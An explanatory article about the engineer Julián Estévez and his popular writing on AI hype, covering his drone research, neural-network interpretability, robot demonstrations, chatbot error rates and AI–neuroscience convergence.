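# Julián Estévez's Articles on Exaggerated Claims about Artificial Intelligence

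## Who is Julián Estévez, and how do his articles reach readers?

Julián Estévez Sanz is an engineer and computer scientist at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU), in northern Spain, where he works on drones and other mobile robots. He also writes about robotics and artificial intelligence for people outside the field. His Spanish articles appear in The Conversation, a news site written by academics, and his English ones on the science blog Mapping Ignorance. Some of these articles discuss press coverage of AI, as part of a wider debate about hype, meaning public claims that go beyond the evidence for what a technology can do.

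Estévez came to AI from engineering. According to the biography beside his English articles, he took a master's degree in industrial engineering at the University of Navarra in 2009 and a doctorate in computer science at UPV/EHU in 2016. His stated research interests are the modelling of mechanical systems, control engineering and robotics. *Julian Estevez*, a profile on the robotics news site Robohub, lists his Navarra degrees as mechanical engineering. The discrepancy is small, since industrial engineering in Spain is a broad course that includes mechanics. The profile also places him in UPV/EHU's Computational Intelligence Group in Donostia (San Sebastián). He was an assistant professor when Robohub wrote the profile and has since become an associate professor.

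### What he knows at first hand

Much of his research concerns quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. A quadrotor can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but its controller can adjust only the four rotor speeds, so it can't control every motion separately. To fly forward, for instance, the aircraft first has to tilt. A load hung from a cable makes control harder because it swings and drags the aircraft off course, and a poor correction makes the load swing more. If several quadrotors carry one long hose, each also disturbs the others.

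Estévez has published on most of this. One university list, EHU's *Julian Estevez Sanz-rekin lankidetzan egindako argitalpenak*, includes a 2024 review of how quadrotors carry loads on cables and a 2022 paper on modelling "deformable linear objects" (such as ropes and hoses) that teams of quadrotors carry together. Another, EHU's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Julian Estevez Sanz*, includes a second 2024 review, on AI for drone control, in the journal *Drones*, and two papers from the same year on how drones avoid collisions with one another. One of those papers describes a decentralised method, in which each drone works out its own path without a central computer. The other uses a low-cost camera system.

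So when he writes about whether a drone can find its way or a robot can cope outside a laboratory, he is writing about his own field. His work extends beyond drones. *Publicacions de Julián Estévez Sanz*, on research.science.eus, lists 39 publications, including one on a "virtual sensor" for natural-gas power-generation engines, which is software that estimates nitrogen oxide emissions from other measurements. He also co-wrote a review of machine-learning tools that helped doctors make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. This work shows that he knows how to use machine learning, but it is some distance from research on how large language models work, and further from neuroscience or consciousness. He is informed about those subjects but doesn't specialise in them, so his arguments about them have to be judged mostly on their merits rather than on his publication record.

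In his own speaker profile, Sessionize's *Julian Estevez*, he offers technical due diligence for venture capital firms, which means checking whether a company's technology works before they invest. He also assesses whether AI and robotics projects are feasible, has advised startups, serves as a European Commission expert on AI ethics and digital education, and lists large language models among his skills. Someone who does this work probably sees many inflated claims. The work also gives him a business tie to the industry he comments on, which readers may want to know about.

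Estévez's work for the public goes back at least to 2016, the year of his doctorate. *The Quadrotor Workshop in Science Week* (Estévez, 2016), presented at a conference in San Sebastián that October, describes a drone workshop as a way to spread technical and scientific applications in society.

### The Conversation and its reprints

The Conversation began in Australia in 2011 and opened its Spanish edition in 2018. Academics write the articles on subjects close to their research. Professional editors rework each draft for general readers, and the author approves the result before publication. Authors must declare their funding and any relevant outside interests. The editors check that a piece is clear and that its author is qualified to write it, but they don't send it to other specialists for peer review.

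The Conversation publishes under a Creative Commons licence, so any outlet may reprint an article for free if it credits the author and The Conversation and doesn't change the substance of the text. This is how an academic's article can appear on a specialist site or in a newspaper in another country. In a typical case, Robohub reprinted Johal's *Tesla's Optimus robot isn't very impressive* with The Conversation's credit and the author's funding statement at the foot.

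Reprints can shorten an article's credits, so readers may mistake another writer's work for Estévez's. He did not write *El negocio de la IA amenaza con convertir la ciencia en pseudociencia*, a fierce attack on the AI business for sowing confusion and selling whatever it can, which the Argentine newspaper La Voz reprinted from The Conversation. A reader might connect its subject with him, and the note at the end gives the author's affiliation as UPV/EHU. However, the author signs as a *catedrático*, or full professor, while Estévez is a *profesor agregado*, one grade below.

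One Conversation article that is certainly his is about drones in the war in Ukraine, not hype. *Drones, un aliado bélico inesperado* ("Drones, an unexpected ally in war"; Estévez Sanz, 2023) came out on 16 May 2023. It opens with a Facebook message of 24 February 2022 in which Ukraine's defence minister asked civilians to hand their drones to experienced pilots, or to join the patrols themselves if they could fly. Estévez writes that thousands of drones began to arrive from that day on, from inside and outside the country. The subject is well within his speciality. This is only one confirmed title, so he may have written more for the site.

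UNOFAR, a Chilean association of retired military officers, republished the article on its website with Estévez's name, post and university and the original date. The date of the reprint is uncertain, and so is whether UNOFAR kept the original headline, though the licence allows few changes to the text. An article in Telos, the magazine of the Spanish foundation Fundación Telefónica, opens with the same passage, except for one comma. The summary above it compares the drones in Ukraine with the arrival of aviation more than a century ago and predicts a new geopolitics. It is unclear whether the text appeared first in Telos or in The Conversation.

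The Conversation counts an article's readers, including those who come through reprints, but reports the figures only to authors and their universities. No public readership figure, citation or published reply has come to light for the drone article, which is weak evidence about how many people read it. A reprint does not imply endorsement, since an association of retired officers would have reason to reprint an article about drones in war whether or not its members agreed with Estévez.

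Estévez's English articles are on Mapping Ignorance, a blog that belongs to UPV/EHU's Chair of Scientific Culture. The chair's director has also presided over the advisory committee of The Conversation's Spanish edition. The blog's archive has four articles by Estévez, without dates. Two are close to his research, one on robot navigation on Mars and one on teams of quadrotors that carry ropes or hoses. The other two cover AI more broadly. One is about what people mean when they say that nobody understands how AI makes decisions, and the other is about the convergence of AI and neuroscience.

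The usual dividing line for writing on AI is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. "Everything changed" that day, according to the prologue of a collection on AI in education by the Organisation of Ibero-American States, OEI (2025). The drone article appeared five and a half months later. The neuroscience article is probably older than ChatGPT, because it begins with researchers' warnings of an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up. That worry fits the years before the release better than the boom after it.

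### How a language model produces text

Deep learning is the technique behind most of the AI that these articles discuss. A deep-learning system is a network of simple computing units arranged in many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. During training, the system compares its output with the right answer, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the network can, for example, tell a drone from a bird, even though no programmer wrote a rule for doing so.

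A large language model is a network of this kind that learns to predict text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. After "the drone landed on the", it might give "roof" 20 percent and "ground" 15 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of others. In training, the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again, until the answer is finished.

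This first stage yields a system that can continue any document. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. For recent models, they add extensive practice on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The training that shapes the system's predictions now rewards correct results as well as plausible text, so "it only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how the system produces text but a poor guide to what it can do.

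ChatGPT is also the standard example of generative AI, which *ChatGPT y el boom de la IA generativa* (Bellolio, 2023) defines as AI that uses existing data to produce text, images, video or music.

### Demonstrations and capabilities

Many arguments about hype come from confusing demonstrations with capabilities. A demonstration shows a system working once, often under conditions its maker chose. A capability is something the system does reliably under all the conditions someone claims for it. A video of a robot folding one shirt is a demonstration. To have the capability, the robot would need to fold whatever comes out of the dryer, on most days, in most homes.

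A robot can succeed several times in front of an audience and still be unreliable. If it fails at a task with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose we rule out only those failure rates that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. One success is then compatible with a robot that fails 95 percent of the time. Thirty successes bring the limit down to about 10 percent, and it takes about 300 to reach 1 percent. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time still drops about ten objects on a day when it handles a thousand. These limits assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet, so even 300 successes are weaker evidence if the maker picked the room, the objects and the best take.

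Audiences can't always tell whether a robot is acting on its own. In October 2024, Tesla presented its Cybercab robotaxi in Los Angeles while its humanoid robot, Optimus, mingled with the guests. EFE's *El robot humanoide de Tesla presentado con el Cybercab era controlado remotamente* reports that several attendees concluded that people were guiding the robots' conversation and responses remotely, which is known as teleoperation. One guest, Robert Scoble, said the robots used AI only to walk. If so, the event was good evidence about the robots' bodies and walking, but it showed almost nothing about whether they could hold a conversation unaided.

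A modest demonstration can mislead in the other direction, because a prototype's weak performance is evidence about that prototype and goes out of date when the next version arrives. Johal, writing about an earlier presentation of Optimus, thought the robot's use was still unclear and that a humanoid would have to do something people can't to justify its price. But she was hopeful about the project, which was at a very early stage and backed by a company with the money to continue.

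The same caution applies to chatbots. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. A screenshot of either answer is only a demonstration. A test with hundreds of questions, fixed in advance, comes closer to measuring a capability, as long as the questions resemble the work people want the system to do.

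## Which claims about AI and robots do the articles dispute, and were they right?

Estévez's five confirmed articles dispute few claims about AI and robots. In one, he questions a claim that technology journalists often repeat, that nobody understands how AI makes decisions. In another, he reports a warning that interest in AI was about to collapse. The other three describe drones and robots, and none of the five is about chatbots or humanoids. Other academics who write for the same public have made firmer statements about what chatbots and humanoids can't do, and the evidence of 2026 is a better test of their statements than of his.

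### "We don't understand how AI takes decisions"

Estévez writes that specialist media sometimes announce in headlines that people don't understand how AI reaches its decisions, and he links to six examples, all about deep learning. He then asks what exactly is not understandable, if engineers can get the algorithms to work and build advanced applications with them.

The headline mixes up the calculation with the reason for its result. Engineers know the whole calculation, and can print every weight in a network, repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer. But they usually lack a short explanation of why the answer was "drone" and not "bird", or of what change in the picture would have reversed it. Even in a small network with ten layers of 100 units, one pixel can influence the result along 100^10 different paths, a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Each path can be understood, but there are too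 many for anyone to work out a reason from them.

Researchers can cover parts of an image to see when the answer changes, or look for patterns inside the network that match a recognisable concept. In late 2026 these methods still explained some decisions and left many others obscure. The headlines were therefore wrong as a claim that engineers have no idea what their systems compute, but fair as a claim that engineers often can't give the reason for a particular output. A doctor, for example, could check every multiplication behind a diagnosis and still not know whether the network had relied on the patient's lung or on a mark that the hospital's equipment left in the corner of the X-ray.

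Six links show that the phrase was in use, but not how common it was. To find that out, someone would have to sample press coverage by a fixed rule and count how often the phrase appears.

The wording of claims about AI can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype* (2022) quotes computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's checklist of reporting mistakes. They say journalists mislead readers when they repeat publicity uncritically, overuse pictures of robots, play down a tool's limitations or attribute agency to it. Kapoor's example of the last mistake is "AI is grading your homework". "AI takes decisions" has the same fault, since it leaves out the people who chose the training data and agreed to act on the output. Such wording may even make the product look better, since a machine beyond human understanding sounds more powerful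 than a formula with too many terms.

### The winter that didn't come

In his neuroscience article, Estévez describes an AI winter in which scientists lose interest, institutions cut their funding drastically, and the subject fades from public debate. He adds that it wouldn't be the first. Funders in Britain and the United States cut back in the 1970s, and the market for "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules, collapsed around 1990.

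Hype is part of the usual explanation for these collapses. Promoters promise too much, funders back them, the results disappoint and the funders withdraw. The unrelated article on AI and pseudoscience in The Conversation similarly argues that exaggerated claims seriously damage AI's reputation as a science. It cites a 2009 article by Jonathan Grudin, who traced sharp swings in interest, funding and real progress in the field.

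By December 2026, none of the three signs had appeared. Scientific interest, funding and public attention all grew after the release of ChatGPT. The warning set no deadline, and a winter could still come, but it was wrong as a forecast for the next few years. Estévez was reporting a forecast by researchers he cites, which doesn't mean he shared it. There was plenty of hype in those years, but the systems improved fast enough to sustain funding.

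### Absent, far off or impossible

Someone who doubts a machine's abilities may mean that it can't do something yet, that it won't for a long time, or that no machine ever will. Testing existing machines is enough to show that they lack an ability, though the result may no longer hold for the next model. To show that the ability is far off, a critic has to name the obstacles and estimate how fast engineers are overcoming them. To show that it is impossible, a critic needs an argument that covers every future design, and the claim is refuted if even one machine succeeds.

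Estévez's robotics articles are mostly about obstacles. In his article on Mars, he writes that people expect robots to enter daily life in transport, assistance and factories, and he names navigation as a problem that attracts researchers. Vehicles outdoors can use GPS, but assistance and factory robots work indoors, where the signal is usually too weak. A robot that only counts its wheel turns soon gets lost, because a one-degree error in its heading puts it about 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres. It therefore has to recognise landmarks and correct its estimated position, often while it is still drawing the map. This obstacle was real and still is, but engineers found a way to handle it, and ordinary robot vacuum cleaners now map the rooms they clean.

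His article on teams of quadrotors mentions Amazon's delivery drone as the best-known case of one aircraft carrying one object. He doesn't dispute Amazon's plans, but their history shows that the three judgments can differ. In December 2013, Jeff Bezos said on American television that the service might be four or five years away. Amazon made a trial delivery in England in 2016 and started delivering to customers in two American towns in late 2022. A sceptic in 2013 would have been about right to call the service far off, but wrong to call it impossible.

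Estévez thought military drones were more important than many people had expected. In his 2023 article, he calls them an unexpected ally in war, and that judgment has held. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, analysts at the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in February 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. The prediction of a "new geopolitics" in the summary above the Telos version is too vague to check.

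Predictions about household robots are also often vague about timing. In *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* (2022), Hereid, a mechanical engineer at Ohio State University, wrote that nobody had yet used humanoid robots reliably outside laboratories. Hereid expected many special-purpose machines soon but thought general-purpose home robots were "still a long way off".

A Los Angeles Times column carried by Magzter describes how Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made a mission of countering exaggerated claims about technology. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, including one about a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. If a company sells such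 a robot in 2028, his prediction will be clearly wrong.

### What Tesla's robots showed in October 2024

Estévez has no confirmed article on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, but Tesla's October 2024 event is a useful example of how to examine a demonstration step by step. Guests saw the robots walk among them, chat and serve drinks. Elon Musk told them Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn.

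The guests in EFE's report concluded that people were guiding the robots remotely. If so, the conversations were evidence only of a good audio link. Serving a drink successfully shows a little more, because the hand has to grip the cup and the motors have to hold it steady. But it doesn't show that the robot's software could find the cup, or would notice if it was about to spill.

The evidence covers one evening at a venue that Tesla had prepared, with no published count of failures or rescues. The test did not include lawns, dogs or children. It supports only the claim that Optimus could walk among people on suitable ground and that its arms could do simple jobs with human help.

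Engineers use teleoperation to teach robots, so it is not in itself a trick. A person does a task through the robot's body while a computer records the camera images and the motor commands, and a network then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. A teleoperated robot may therefore be at an early stage of learning the job. The audience is mistaken only if it credits the software with the operator's skill. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had seen this danger in Tesla's 2022 presentation of the robot. According to the Los Angeles Times, he and others objected to the suggestion that AI systems could outdo people without human guidance.

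### Robots in 2026

Robots have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, Microsiervos' *Robots*, the robotics page of a Spanish technology blog, reported that Google's Gemini Robotics 2 could walk, collaborate and tie knots after a few hours of training. Tying knots is impressive because, as Estévez's research shows, a rope changes shape whenever something touches it, so the robot has to keep revising its plan. In April, the same blog reported that Ace, a table-tennis robot, had won some matches under official rules against elite and professional players.

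Humanoids have also left the laboratory. Agility Robotics' Digit began paid work in an American warehouse in 2024, moving plastic containers, so Hereid's statement about the laboratory is out of date, at least for narrow jobs. His longer-range judgment has held up better. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said that a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

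A robot that does one task well is still far from being able to do whatever its owner asks. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish about 36 percent of its attempts (0.95^20). At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 82 percent. To finish 99 percent of its attempts, it needs to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

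A robot can finish far more chores if it can notice a mistake and try again. If the robot that succeeds at 95 percent of steps notices nine out of ten of its errors and can retry once, its success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3 percent. It then finishes about 86 percent of its chores instead of 36, with no improvement to its hands.

Parolari (2026), in *Le pedimos a los robots que trabajen, decidan y convivan con nosotros*, reports on a review of 40 studies, which found that robots perceive objects, learn movements and choose actions with growing precision, but that almost none can detect when they are wrong. They have trouble anticipating what will happen, interpreting people, and stopping when their decisions are no longer reliable. This supports "not yet" better than a video of a clumsy robot would, because better hands won't solve these problems.

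### Chatbots, reasoning and guesswork

No article by Estévez on generative AI has been found, so his views on it cannot be assessed. His university colleague Etxebarria Ecenarro has made the very strong claim that modern AI systems are useful tools but not intelligences, because they completely lack even the basic features of intelligence. These features, he says, include consciousness and the capacities to think, abstract, infer and comprehend. He allows that inference may be the easiest of these to build into a machine, since logic is a solid branch of mathematics.

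Performance tests can check at least two items on that list, abstraction and inference. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. On this evidence, the phrase "completely lack" looked close to the truth in March.

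By November it was plainly false. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). For that run, the testers used software adapted to OpenAI's models to pass information to the model and carry out its moves. With the standard software, the model scored 70.3 percent. Either score is far too high for a system that can't infer or abstract at all. The scores are weaker evidence about whether the model comprehends anything or is conscious.

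Lopez de Mantaras (2024), in *¿Es realmente inteligente la IA?*, argues that scientists should use AI as a tool and not as an oracle, and that companies, the media and even researchers often exaggerate its abilities. One problem he describes is data contamination, in which information from the test gets into the training data, which can make a high score misleading. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a kind of problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60, or 68 percent. Unfamiliar environments reduce this risk, which is one reason to take the ARC-AGI-3 result seriously.

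Lopez de Mantaras also complains of unrepresentative samples, results that depend on particular modelling choices, and researchers who don't publish their code and data. He points to two heavily publicised papers in *Nature* in December 2023. His description fits a pair on new materials, one of which reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined that work in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials, so his complaint was justified in that case. It is weaker where others can check an AI's result completely, as they can with a proof checker in mathematics.

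Chatbots also confidently state falsehoods, and the late-2026 figures differ widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score. The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so if a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59 percent means it answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer the other 16.

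In October, the firm had put the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at only 4 percent. So a critic can still say that some of the best chatbots make things up, but not that every chatbot must do so at a rate far above 4 percent. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

The way tests are scored helps to explain the guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess can never lower the score, so training on such tests rewards guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. For a household robot with a pan of hot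 oil, where a mistake might do 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is about 95 percent, and the robot can apply the rule only if it can reliably estimate its own chance of success.

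## What does Estévez say about machine understanding and consciousness?

In his confirmed articles, Estévez doesn't say whether a chatbot understands language or whether a machine could be conscious. He comes closest in two older English pieces on Mapping Ignorance. One, published on 14 August 2017, is about how well people understand neural networks, and the other is about what AI can borrow from research on the brain. His only confirmed later article is about drones in Ukraine, so there is no evidence of whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

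### A theorem about what networks can do

Estévez (2017) answers the question in his title, *What does the "we don't understand how artificial intelligence takes decisions" statement mean?*, with the universal approximation theorem. He starts with a small network that has one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

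Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded range, and any margin of error ε, however small. According to the theorem, some number of hidden units, with suitable values of *v*, *w* and *b*, will satisfy

|*f*(*x*) − Σ *v*ᵢ σ(*w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ)| < ε

for every *x* in the range. The proof for the sigmoid dates from 1989.

A very large weight makes the sigmoid rise so steeply that it is almost a step, and the bias sets where the step comes. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow bump. A row of these bumps, each as high as the curve at that point, approximates the whole curve. A hundred bumps are enough to follow *y* = *x*² from 0 to 1 to within about 0.01.

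Estévez's argument from this theorem has four premises and a conclusion:

1. With enough hidden units and the right weights and biases, a network can approximate any continuous function.
2. There are infinitely many ways to set the weights and biases, and the output is sensitive to them.
3. Scientists know the mathematics and can see which outputs go with which inputs, but they can't predict how training will tune the network.
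4. Deep networks have many hidden layers, and so many more numbers to tune.
5. Therefore scientists don't understand exactly how these networks learn, and the networks may learn things that nobody planned.

The conclusion is right, but the theorem does little to support it. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, and people don't consider polynomials mysterious. An infinite number of possible settings isn't a problem in itself either. A straight line can have infinitely many slopes, but a textbook formula finds the best one for a set of points.

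Estévez also later drops the theorem's conditions when he writes that networks can approximate "any function that you can imagine". A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point is a counterexample, because a sigmoid network's output is continuous and will therefore be wrong by about 0.5 or more somewhere near the jump. The theorem also guarantees only that a good network exists, not that training will find it.

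A better explanation of the difficulty is that very different networks can fit the same training examples. Suppose the examples are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*² fit them with zero training error, but at *x* = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. The training error therefore can't show which rule the network has learned. Real networks train on far more examples, but they can also fit them in many more ways.

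### Knowing the training, explaining the answer

The engineer Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991, when he was teaching a computer to steer a military Humvee. He drove while a camera filmed the road, and a network learned to turn the wheel as he did. He knew the training procedure completely, but when the vehicle swerved at a bridge, he had to test the network with different images to find out why. It had been using the grass at the roadside to steer by, and the bridge had no grass.

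Pomerleau knew how the network had been trained, which explained why it usually steered well, but he needed those tests to explain the swerve. An article in Scientific American says later researchers followed his example and did "the equivalent of neuroscience" on their networks. It quotes Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, who isn't satisfied with a system that only tells cats from dogs and wants to be able to say what the difference is.

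Estévez's title is about decisions, but his answer is about learning, and researchers can make progress on one without the other. Pomerleau explained a decision without being able to predict the tuning. Researchers can also predict some of the results of learning without explaining a decision. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average prediction error falls predictably as the model grows. With enough data and training, ten times as many parameters (the weights and biases) cut the error by about 16 percent. Developers can therefore forecast part of the result of training before they start, which Estévez's third premise doesn't allow for. But they can't tell from the average error which skills or bad habits the model will pick up, so his warning about unplanned learning still holds.

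People who have to act on an answer often need a reason for it. Another Scientific American article describes US intelligence analysts who welcomed an AI model. Their one reservation was whether they could explain it to someone like the secretary of defense. Jason Matheny, then director of the research agency IARPA, imagined a model that warned of a North Korean attack on Alaska. He said decision-makers don't want to suspect that the system is wrong without knowing why.

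Good average accuracy wouldn't remove that worry. Suppose a model catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. If an attack comes on one day in 10,000, only about one warning in 100 will be real. The official needs to know what set off this warning so someone can check it.

### What AI could borrow from the brain

The second article, *The convergence of neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, cites only a 2017 review in the journal *Neuron* by Demis Hassabis and three colleagues. Estévez's author page lists the article above the August 2017 piece, so he probably wrote it later. He reports warnings of an AI winter but says he "wouldn't be so sure" that research would decline, and he was right. He also thought that general AI, or more human-like systems, were "still ages" away, though he gave no number of years and didn't define general AI. As of December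 2026, his estimate looks too pessimistic for work done on a computer, where one system can write, program, solve mathematical problems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. It looks more reasonable for a robot in an ordinary home.

Estévez begins his case for bringing the two fields together with the fact that people learn in ways that are difficult for networks. The brain can suggest new algorithms. It can also support existing ones, because an algorithm that scientists find at work in the brain is a more plausible component of general intelligence. He concludes that neither field will be able to advance without the other.

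The best-known example of such support comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Many versions calculate a prediction error, δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now), where *r* is the reward received, *V* is the total future reward predicted from a situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that some dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like δ. The cells fire at an unexpected reward, stop responding to the reward once a signal predicts it, and go quiet if the predicted reward doesn't come.

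This is good evidence that the brain uses something like the algorithm, but not that an intelligent machine has to use it or that methods the brain lacks won't work. The usual way of training deep networks sends error signals backwards through the layers, and neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain does this in the same form.

Estévez also overstates what reinforcement learning has shown. He acknowledges that it needs hundreds or thousands of trials, but then writes that its combination with deep networks "has proved to be valid" for simulating how children gain experience and common sense. The leading system of this kind, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games. It stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, which is the "episodic memory" Estévez mentions. It trained on about 38 days of play for each game, while the human tester in the same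 study practised for about two hours. This is a strong result in game-playing but poor evidence about how children learn. Estévez also doesn't mention that the *Neuron* review came from researchers at DeepMind, which had built several of the systems the review praises.

He covers three other abilities:

- **Attention.** Early image networks gave every pixel equal priority, whereas people look at the parts that matter. Estévez expected attention to reduce the amount of calculation. The attention in language models works differently, because the model compares each token with those before it to decide which ones are relevant. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.
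- **Continual learning.** A network that learns a second task tends to overwrite the first. A method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty, (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)², to the error on the new task. Here θᵢ\* is the value of a weight after the first task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much that task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. Moving an important weight is therefore expensive. Estévez describes the aim as learning new things "without losing any information", but a penalty only reduces the loss.
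- **Learning from few examples.** A child can recognise a handwritten letter in many people's writing. Estévez describes networks that use experience of related problems to learn a new concept from a single example. Large language models later became good at a version of this, since they can often pick up a task from a few examples in the user's message, with no change to their weights.

These were sensible subjects to choose, and reinforcement learning is now a standard part of chatbot training. But Estévez was wrong that AI couldn't advance without neuroscience. Language models improved mostly because developers trained larger networks on more text with more computing power, without waiting for discoveries about the brain. The order has partly reversed, since some researchers now study networks the way neuroscientists study brains.

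### Understanding without consciousness

Estévez writes of a machine understanding something once, in the passage on reinforcement learning, where he says a network can draw on stored experience "to understand a process with a certain complexity". From the context, he seems to mean that the network builds an internal model of the process that helps it choose what to do. A network might have such a model of a video game without grasping what any word means. His handwriting example doesn't involve meaning either, since a system can recognise the letter *m* in any handwriting without being able to read.

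Estévez writes about learning, attention, memory and planning, but his claims about them don't settle whether a machine with these abilities would be conscious. All four are mental functions, and the philosopher David Chalmers separates explaining what a mind does from explaining why any of it comes with subjective experience, which he calls the "hard problem". As Martins-Costa and Prazeres-Martins (2025) summarise the distinction in *Conciencia e Inteligencia en la Era de los Grandes Modelos de Lenguaje*, science can explain behaviour and mental functions by finding the mechanisms that perform them, but a full account of those mechanisms still seems to leave the experience unexplained.

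Estévez mentions researchers who want to simulate an entire brain, down to its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but he doesn't ask whether the simulated brain would feel anything. He says they hope to learn how the brain learns and perceives, and how to fight mental illness. He also reports their estimate that a million lines of code would be enough, and he doesn't challenge it. A short program might describe how a typical synapse works, but a human brain has something like 100 trillion of them, and the program would also need data on how strong each one is. At one byte per synapse, that comes to 100 terabytes of data, which someone would first have to measure.
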